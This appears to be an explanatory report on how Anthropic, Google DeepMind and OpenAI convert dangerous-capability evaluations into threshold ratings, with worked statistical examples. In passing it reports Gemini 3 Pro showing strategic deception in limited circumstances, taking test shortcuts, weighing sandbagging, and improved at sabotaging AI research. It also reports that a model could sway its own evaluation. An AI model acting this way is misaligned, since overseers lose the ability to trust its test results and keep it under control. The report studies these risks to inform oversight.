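A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The concern is how many people could attempt an attack.

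A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic defines the terms in footnotes. The experts are "world-leading specialists", of whom there are perhaps hundreds. The users are a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Anthropic compares what this team could do with the model to what it could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

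Such a team might have money and competent biologists but nobody who has ever designed a new agent. A model that finds the relevant papers and saves the team weeks of reading may be very useful, but it does not meet CB-2. It would meet CB-2 if it let the team complete the entire process, from designing the agent and checking that it works to preparing and spreading it, without recruiting one of those specialists.

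Anthropic adopted this wording on May 26, 2026, about two weeks before it released Mythos 5. It said it wanted the threshold to match the danger more closely. Verdicts on novel weapons from before that date were based on a slightly different threshold.

Neither definition includes a test score. Reviewing the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the new model does not meet CB-2 but asks what higher result would have met it. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", though usually well. In its policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. This is honest about the state of the science, but readers have to trust the company's judgment of how near a model is to a threshold.

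### Risk Reports

Version 3 also introduced the Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers considered, the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, and the protections in place. It must estimate the remaining risk for each danger and overall. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk, an explanation the older ratings did not include.

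Anthropic aims to be more thorough in these reports than in its system cards. In the August 2026 report, the summary of findings takes about four pages, and the chapter on misalignment includes a section on how its argument could fail.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve it. Outside review is required only when the Trust requests it, or when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the published version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic says it is working towards regular public review.

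Under this arrangement, the Risk Report contains the overall assessment, and the system card mainly explains whether the new model changes it. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic opened the safety findings on Claude Opus 5 by comparing it with Fable 5. It wrote that Fable 5 had posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying properties. In September, Anthropic wrote that alignment risk for Claude Opus 5.5 "remains" low, as set out in the August report. Referring to an earlier assessment is a sensible way to avoid repeating a long argument, but any error in that assessment would carry over to each later card that relied on it.

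### How an executive summary is built

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 opens with a summary of about four pages, with a paragraph or more on each of seven subjects: the Responsible Scaling Policy's risk areas, cybersecurity, harmful requests, work as an agent, alignment, model welfare and general capabilities. The opening paragraph, on the risk areas, contains all the verdicts under the policy. The rest of the summary mostly compares the models with earlier ones.

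The statements that look like ratings take several forms:

| Subject | Form in the summary | Doubt stated there | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Threshold: has CB-1 capabilities | "Some uncertainty", apparently shared with CB-2 | Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident that any model passes |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Threshold: falls short of CB-2 | "Some uncertainty" | Anthropic lists weaknesses such as poor strategic judgment |
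| Automated AI research | Risk word: low | None | The detailed verdict is that the model does not cross the threshold |
| Misalignment | Risk word: low, previously very low | Greater uncertainty is the reason for the change | The detailed section treats this danger as applicable to the model |
| Cybersecurity | Comparison: the strongest Claude model so far | None about the ranking | The policy has no cybersecurity threshold |
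| Covert influence campaigns | Test score within the range for a "Tier 2" threshold | "Inconclusive" | The policy has no threshold for manipulation |

The form of a verdict depends more on how Anthropic chose to write the summary than on the evidence. In the detailed section on known weapons, Anthropic gives a threshold and also considers the catastrophic risk, with the safeguards in place, to be "low, but still not negligible". The summary gives only the threshold. For automated research, the summary replaces a finding about what the model cannot do with a statement that risk is low.

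The misalignment entry is the easiest to misunderstand. The policy's threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting on their own and concealing it. According to the detailed section, Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models fit this description. A reader of the summary learns only that the risk is low, and could easily suppose that the model is too limited to be a concern.

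The result on influence campaigns is also easy to miss, because it appears in the paragraph on work as an agent rather than with the other thresholds. A version of the model with its safety training removed scored high enough to suggest it had reached the tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the test uses simulated people. Both are good reasons for doubt, though the first also means the test can no longer provide reassurance.

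The wording also varies between cards. Three weeks later, in the summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic dropped the risk label for automated research and described the evidence instead: the model was far from replacing the company's researchers, and AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. The underlying verdict was the same, though a reader comparing the two summaries might think it had changed.

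For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic again found that the model did not meet CB-2 or the automated research threshold, and again rated misalignment risk as low. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the misalignment rating but rejects the finding on automated research.

### When the safeguards are already in place

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also states that when a model passes a threshold but the necessary protections already exist, Anthropic "may spend less time discussing whether the capability or usage threshold has been crossed". This helps to explain the CB-1 verdict.

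This has happened with CB-1. As a precaution, Anthropic had treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities. Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable, so Anthropic treats it the same way and applies the same kinds of protection. After reporting the tests, Anthropic concludes only that the model's capabilities "may" cross CB-1, but in the summary it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it will "treat" the model as having them, which is closer to the evidence.

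The approach is a sensible use of effort. If the protections will be the same either way, the company gains little by proving that a model has crossed one threshold, and it can concentrate on the threshold that is still in question. The September card has about three pages on automated tests for CB-1 and eight on those for CB-2.

The drawback is that readers now learn little about an individual model from "CB-1", because a model that barely qualifies gets the same rating as one far beyond the threshold. The same is true of OpenAI's High rating in biology. This difference would matter if someone found a reliable way around the classifiers, because the danger would then depend on how much help the model could give without them.

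The same could happen with CB-2. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 falls short of CB-2, but it already restricts some advanced biology research on the model. If a model does cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3 protections to more uses. The more of that plan it carries out early, the less a finding on CB-2 would change in practice. Under the rule in the September card, Anthropic could then assume that a future model meets CB-2 and shorten the discussion. Users might be no less safe, but the public would learn less about the weaknesses that currently keep the models below the threshold, such as a lack of new ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

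## Google DeepMind's ratings: critical capability levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels (CCLs). A model that has reached an alert threshold but not the CCL above it is, in the company's judgment, close to having a dangerous ability. OpenAI and Anthropic ratings show only which thresholds a model has passed.

### How the company sets the two lines

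Google DeepMind (2024) introduced critical capability levels (CCLs) in May 2024. To set one, staff work out how a model could cause severe harm in an area, then define the CCL as the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to that harm. The first CCLs, in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of building better AI.

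The reasoning is most concrete in cybersecurity. To assess Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware and state espionage. It split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions. Specialists estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of it AI might automate. It judges a model's danger by how much cheaper the model makes such attacks.

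The company has less evidence in other areas. It calls its harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. For machine learning R&D, it attempted no numerical estimate and set the critical capability levels by overall judgment.

An early warning evaluation tests a model for a dangerous ability and shows how close the model is to a critical capability level (CCL). Google DeepMind runs these tests before a new model's first general release, and again if a later version is much more capable. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing power, because anyone misusing it would do the same.

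The company sets the alert threshold below the CCL because it does not test continuously. A model just under a CCL at one assessment could improve with further training and pass it before the next. The gap is meant to leave time to prepare. Alerts can also use evidence other than test scores. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) allowed the alert for ML R&D to use evidence of how much AI had sped up the company's own research. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) allows alerts in every area to use expert assessments and other evidence.

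### What follows an alert

Suppose that a new model passes the alert threshold for cybersecurity. The company then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Staff assess how close the model is to the CCL and analyse the risk, with outside experts if necessary. They may use harder tests, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro.
2. The company decides whether the model has reached the CCL, with a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and its scenarios of harm. If it can't tell, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies protections accordingly.
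3. If the company judges that the model has not reached the CCL, the framework treats the severe risk as acceptable for release. The company need not write a safety case, a reviewable argument that protections have reduced the risk enough, which it would owe at the CCL.
4. The company still draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on protections, such as monitoring users or securing the model against theft. If the risk is acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

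Version 3.1 added the option to change the threshold in response to an alert. For a model "quite distant" from a CCL, version 3.0 suggested additional assessments to show when stronger protections were needed. Raising the threshold is reasonable if the company originally set it too low, but a later, more capable model could then fall below the new threshold and carry no alert.

The company could still release a model that reached a CCL if it judged that its protections had made the remaining risk acceptable. Among other factors, it may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker protections.

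### The levels in versions 3.0 and 3.1

Version 3.0 appeared in September 2025 and had CCLs in five areas. Google DeepMind (2025) announced harmful manipulation as a new area. Misalignment had an earlier form in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which had levels for "deceptive alignment". Two of the five areas were "exploratory", meaning that the company considered its methods immature.

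| Area | CCLs in version 3.0 | Change in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift level 1: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Adds a lower level for significant but not severe harm |
| Cybersecurity | Uplift level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No lower level |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Level 1: can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable consequence | No lower level |
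| ML R&D | Acceleration level 1: its use has substantially sped up AI progress. Automation level 1: can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Combined with misalignment; both CCLs remain |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Instrumental reasoning level 1: aware and stealthy enough that it might significantly undermine human control if there were no extra protections. Level 2: the same, even with its outputs monitored | Level 1 becomes a lower level; level 2 disappears |

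"Uplift" means the help a model gives beyond what people could get without generative AI.

The lower levels in version 3.1, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. An alert threshold, by contrast, only warns that a CCL may be near. When a model reaches a TCL, the company must assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before release, but it does not need a safety case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes TCLs as a way to track some risks earlier. It also notes a higher security standard for models at the misuse CCLs, with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers.

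The framework now has firmer rules for misalignment but puts it in a lower category. The definition of the new TCL for stealth and situational awareness is almost word for word that of instrumental reasoning level 1. Version 3.0 called that level "critical", but it was only illustrative and had no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Now it has such a rule, and a model that reaches it will get periodic risk assessments that also cover sensitive uses inside Google. But the framework now classes the potential harm from a model that might significantly undermine human control as significant rather than severe, so a future card could truthfully report that such a model had reached no CCL.

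### Gemini 3 Pro, area by area

The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro uses version 3.0. Every verdict in its summary table is "CCL not reached". The cybersecurity alert appears only in the findings column, as "Alert threshold met", so someone who read only the verdicts would miss it. The alert is also missing from the short summary at the end of the report, where Google DeepMind states that the model reached no CCL and was acceptable to deploy.

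The alert came from 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, each testing a single skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. To check the CCL, the company used 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, where the model might have to break in, map the network and then break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The table row is a fair summary because it gives both scores, but it omits several qualifications. A challenge counted as solved if one of 75 attempts succeeded. On two of the 11 solved challenges, the model found an unintended shortcut, though experts who read the records concluded that it could probably have solved them without it. The model also had better tools and more steps than earlier models, so some of the improvement may come from the test conditions.

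The more important gap is in the results for the 13 harder challenges, which the company called preliminary. The score of "0/13 solved end-to-end" doesn't show how far the model got, because a model that failed at the last step of every challenge would score the same as one that failed at the first.

In the CBRN row, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3 Pro's information as accurate and "occasionally actionable", but generally not new or detailed enough to help attackers significantly. Most of the detailed results support this. Experts who tried to extract help with each stage of an attack found that, compared with what they could find on the web, the model mainly saved time. Outside testers of the chemical and biological risks found that it might also save time for people with technical training, but was of little use to others and sometimes made things worse for them.

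The single row for four kinds of weapon makes the nuclear results look more reassuring than they are. The model's nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, though the company said they contained little that was not already on the web. Outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second of four grades, but did not think its answers were complete enough to give significant help.

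The CBRN verdict also relied partly on a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories that compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Such trials are useful because written questions are a poor test of practical laboratory skill. But this one used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other earlier models, its results were preliminary, and Google DeepMind gave no figures from it.

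For harmful manipulation, the company recruited 610 people in the UK. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments. The company measured changes in their opinions and in their willingness to donate or sign a petition. The chatbot was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures but not significantly more so than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not near the alert threshold. The table reports this correctly but omits that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when asked only to help someone decide. The omission is defensible in a verdict on the CCL, which concerns persuasive power, because the company saw no evidence that the increase made the model more persuasive.

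The ML R&D verdict is based on five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering problems that take people several hours each. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest. The table names the two tasks and describes the total as "substantially below the alert threshold", but gives neither the total nor the threshold. This is reasonable evidence for the automation CCL. The acceleration CCL, however, concerns whether AI *has* sped up progress, which no benchmark can measure directly. The company inferred that a model so far from automating the work could not be speeding it up much. The table omits outside testers' finding that the model was better than earlier ones at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.

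The table is least informative on misalignment. It shows that Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth. These tests measure whether the model could exploit its surroundings or avoid oversight, but they are weak evidence of whether it would try to. Outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind's experts accepted that deceptive behaviour might affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary skills. That argument supports the verdict, but the table gives only the low scores, so a reader would not learn that the company's case depended on the model's lack of ability rather than on its honesty.

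The low scores are reliable evidence of limited capability only if the model did not deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". The company checked for sandbagging and found none, although in some records the model identified its environment as artificial. In one stealth test, the model's reasoning included the option of sandbagging but rejected it. An appendix reports these observations.

### What an alert adds to the verdict

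Judged by the CCL verdicts alone, Gemini 3 Pro would look equally safe in cybersecurity, where it passed nearly all of one set of tests, and in ML R&D, where it was well short of the alert threshold. The alert threshold distinguishes the two cases and gives the public some warning before a CCL verdict changes.

An alert gives less information once several models have reached it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached a cybersecurity alert threshold before Gemini 3 Pro did, so the same description covered models that solved 6 of the hard challenges and one that solved 11. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's card, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and the protections stayed in place. ConductAtlas takes the alert as a sign of greater cyber abilities than the previous model's. Google's card may contain other evidence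 for that, but the alert isn't evidence of it, since the previous model had also reached the threshold.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold in 2025, and at first the company could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning and showed no significant change on questions about virology experiments. Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of danger, but these give no sign that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable.

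A change in the standard is a more likely explanation. Google DeepMind describes version 3.0 as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", and Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold on that version. The new standard may well be better, and the company kept its CBRN protections as a precaution. It also disclosed the history on the page before the table. But the table omits it, so someone comparing only the two verdicts would think the danger had decreased.

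Google DeepMind's written account of Gemini 3 Pro gives no score for any alert threshold, and a CCL has no score because the company defines it by expected harm. This makes it harder to judge how close the model is to either one. "Not reached" can describe a model far below the alert threshold, one just above it, or one that specialists cleared after initial doubt.

### Where and when the verdicts appear

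Google's earlier cards often came late. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report, which critics considered a breach of its public commitments. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, promising that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted a governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". By May 9, Google had removed the promise from the card's introduction.

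With Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind split the material into a model card and a 25-page safety report. *Model cards*, the company's list of all its cards, dates the card to November 18, 2025, and the safety report came out the same month. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on February 19, 2026.

Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that a small group of cybersecurity partners received Gemini 4 Argon first, on September 30. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses and consumers would get access, and the model card has the same date. The partners had the model for about two weeks before the public had a card. Version 3.1 of the framework permits this kind of gap because Google may skip the full assessment for small releases to trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

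Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than three times as long as the one for Gemini 3 Pro. It opens with an executive summary of about three pages and includes a separate overview of the framework assessment. CCLs and TCLs have their own sections, and a chapter on "loss of control" combines ML R&D with misalignment. In the ML R&D assessment, Google also addresses the question that could not be answered with RE-Bench. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but reports that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

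On October 28, two weeks after Argon's general release, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented another model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. As of November 23, almost four weeks later, Google DeepMind had no card for Carbon on its list. This does not mean that the company skipped the tests. Its framework counts versions built mainly on the same training run as one model, and requires a new full assessment only when a version has become more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier safety judgment. But several earlier Gemini models had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and the list did not show whether Carbon had reached the CCL.

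## How many test results become one rating

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their ratings differently, but each has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The evidence comes as percentage scores on question sets, results from trials with human participants, and reports by experts who spent a few days trying to get dangerous help out of the model. None of the three frameworks has a formula for combining this evidence into a rating.

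### From scores to a determination

OpenAI describes the steps in the most detail. Testers begin with "scalable evaluations", automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The scores go into the Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects their reliability. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may be a laboratory study, a test by an outside body, or red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model.

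The indicative thresholds are not binding. If a model scores below them, the group may conclude that it lacks the capability. If a model scores above one, the group can still decide either way, because it makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers the quality of the tests. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to prompt it or better software to run it with. A score just below a threshold is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, but OpenAI doesn't specify how far below a score must be.

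Anthropic used a similar process for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Three specialist teams tested the model and reported on it, another team criticised the report, and the company's leaders made the final decision. The testers ran several snapshots (versions saved at different points in training) and counted the highest score from any of them. This is cautious, though the best of several noisy results is usually partly luck. Staff who were under time pressure also used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that ran the tests. Anthropic saw no significant risk in this case but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own assessment this way.

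Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, shows the mix of rule and judgment most clearly, because most of its biology tests have a published pass mark. Anthropic wanted to know whether either model had reached CBRN-3, the weapons threshold that called for ASL-3 protections.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
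| Weapons planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Expert red-teaming | None | Substantially more risk at some stages | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the ability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
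| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | Full success for at least one pathogen | Not achieved | Not achieved |
| General laboratory questions | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Close to human level |

Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one virology task, between the two thresholds on the other, and short of the worrying level on four more tests. Anthropic had no fixed way to weigh these results against each other, and it departed from its own thresholds in both directions. Opus 4 scored 2.53 in the planning trial, below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic considered this too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic ruled out ASL-3 for it. A score between the thresholds called for more evidence, and the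 planning trial and red-teaming provided some.

Both decisions are defensible, partly because the lines are more precise than the tests. In the planning trial, which had eight to ten people per group, the control group averaged 25% and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio of the averages would have been 2.86, over the line. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times 25% is 125%, so no model could reach the upper line if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the maximum score or the marking scheme. It also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term.

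Rules therefore govern individual tests at most. People choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide which results to believe. Anthropic, for example, gave little weight to the weapons knowledge questions because it thought human grading had made the scores unreliable. People also weigh the results together to reach the final rating, without a rule for doing so.

### What an easy test can show

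Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which testers use to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in evaluations, which they use to show that it has crossed one. Most of the tests for Opus 4 were rule-out evaluations. Ruling in is much harder, because the model must succeed consistently at tasks that would be worrying in themselves, and testers usually need a trial with human participants. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists such a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had run a similar study on GPT-4o the year before.

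An easy test can rule out an ability if everyone who has the ability would pass. For example, someone who can't name the parts of an engine can't rebuild one, so failing a naming test shows that they lack the ability. Passing is only weak evidence that they have it, because many people who can name every part couldn't rebuild an engine.

Such a test becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose that 98% of dangerous models, meaning those that could really help a weapon-maker, pass a quiz, and so do 10% of harmless ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 9.8. If, after a few years of general progress, 90% of harmless models pass too, a pass multiplies those odds by less than 1.1. A failure would still suggest that a model is harmless, but hardly any models would fail.

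Testers call such a test saturated. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory questions on which expert virologists average 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that figure, so Anthropic learned little when Opus 4 did too. Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biology tests of eight companies, regard a low score on such question sets as reassuring but a high score as "highly ambiguous". They found that question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In April 2026, SecureBio (2026) tested early versions of GPT-5.5, which outscored every human expert on its question sets. Their results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive.

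A model's failure on a test counts as evidence that it lacks an ability only if the testers got the model to perform at its best. In one automated test of AI research, Anthropic more than doubled Opus 4.6's score by using an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) instead of the standard one.

Opus 4.6 is also a good example of how companies rate a model when test scores no longer settle the question. Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. The model's scores had roughly reached the limit Anthropic had set for ruling this out easily. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, relying mainly on staff impressions of how it handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of the 16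 believed the model could do the job.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how little the survey could establish. The lowest available answer to the crucial question was a chance below 50% within three months, so sixteen people who put the chance at 40% would have produced the same tally as sixteen who put it at zero. Five employees had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and one never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

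### Two precautionary verdicts

Sometimes the tests can't rule out that a model meets a threshold, but nobody has shown that it does. The company then has to choose whether it would rather risk overstating the model's danger or understating it.

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not it had found them necessary. It made this decision before it had Opus 4's test results because it wanted to be ready in time and to start improving the protections through use. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the stand-in tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that it was different in kind from any model they had tested. Even so, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 and might return it to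 ASL-2 after further study. It also says that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, as one would expect, because a model near the threshold passes the easy tests that would rule out a weaker one and so requires slower work.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers both models that have crossed the threshold and models for which crossing "has not been ruled out". Covering both makes sense for planning protections, because a model that can help an attacker can do so whether or not anyone has proved it. But Anthropic also wrote that nobody could yet put a well-grounded number on the risk, so "not ruled out" might mean a remote possibility or a near certainty.

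Ho and Berg found that the biology tests of the time gave no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to build a biological weapon. The tests barely assessed hands-on skill or laboratory access, which sceptics regard as the real obstacles. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in its precaution, because the same tests left the danger plausible. Evidence this weak can also fail to show that a model is safe.

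OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's earlier models had been close to High, and the company reasoned that several improvements since then, even if each looked minor, could together raise a model to High.

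The argument corrects a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before, which is that gradual change can hide the moment when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had the same worry when Opus 4 scored about the same as Sonnet 3.7 on a set of creative biology questions, so it counted the result as only weak evidence.

The test results for ChatGPT agent were mixed:

- On 350 questions about virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40%.
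- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than the other models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
- SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
- Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse. They put its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

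OpenAI had rated o3 below High three months earlier. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, argues that the company had not ruled out dangerous ability in o3 either. o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and the reviewer found no explanation from OpenAI of why this would not meaningfully help a novice. SecureBio did think the agent's skill at combining many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user. But with results this close, a change in how much proof OpenAI wanted may explain the agent's higher rating just as well as the change in ability does.

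OpenAI gave the thinking version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating. But it reported that the test results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a later model specialised in biology, met the threshold for High and fell below Critical. "High in biology" can therefore mean either that OpenAI showed a model meets the threshold or that it did not show the model falls short.

Readers can tell from the text whether a rating is a precaution or reflects demonstrated capability, but the two look the same in a table of ratings. For example, *Risky Business*, an article from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent as it did because it believed there was a "risk" that the agent could meaningfully help novices, and mentions that the rating was a precaution. The difference also matters at higher levels, as when OpenAI could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra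 in August 2026.

### What caution costs: an invented example

Suppose a framework sets its threshold at 100 on some scale of ability, and a new model's true ability is 95. The correct verdict is "does not meet". But the test is imperfect, and its scores are normally distributed around the true ability with a standard deviation of 10.

Under a simple rule, the company compares the score with 100. The model gets a "meets" rating if luck adds at least five points, which is half a standard deviation and happens 31% of the time.

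Under a precautionary rule, the company adds 1.645 standard deviations, or 16.45 points, to the score and clears the model only if the total is below 100, so the score itself must be below 83.55. A model whose true ability is 95 scores that low only 13% of the time, because its score has to fall more than 1.145 standard deviations below its true ability. The other 87% of the time, the company rates it "meets".

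| True ability | "Meets" under the simple rule | "Meets" under the precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| 80 | 2% | 36% |
| 95 | 31% | 87% |
| 100 | 50% | 95% |
| 101 | 54% | 96% |
| 160 | Practically always | Practically always |

The row for 100 shows why a company might accept so many false alarms. A model at the threshold is missed half the time under the simple rule but only 5% of the time under the precautionary one. If a miss could kill thousands of people and a false alarm leads to some unneeded filters, the precautionary rule is clearly better. But under that rule, a reader learns much less about the model from a "meets" rating. The last two rows show that the rating also loses information for a reason unrelated to test error, because models with abilities of 101 and 160 get the same label.

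More accurate testing reduces false alarms under the precautionary rule. If the standard deviation fell to 5, the rule would flag a model at 95 only 74% of the time, and a model at 80 about 1% of the time. Companies can't calculate these rates so neatly, because they don't know the size of the error. OpenAI warns that its margins of error reflect chance differences between attempts at the same problems and leave out some of the variation between problems. The margins can therefore be too narrow. Repeated testing also can't correct for a quiz that measures something other than the ability the threshold describes.

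False alarms also accumulate when a company combines categories. Suppose a model is below the threshold in three categories, each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent. If the overall rating equals the highest of the three, a single false alarm is enough to raise it, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 27%. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard used this rule with four categories, which would bring the chance to about 34%. If the same mistake affected every category at once, the chance would be closer to 10%. People also apply this rule when they describe a model by its worst rating.

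### Cox on risk matrices

Other fields have used coarse ratings for longer. A common tool is the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell's colour gives the level of risk. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) studied the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

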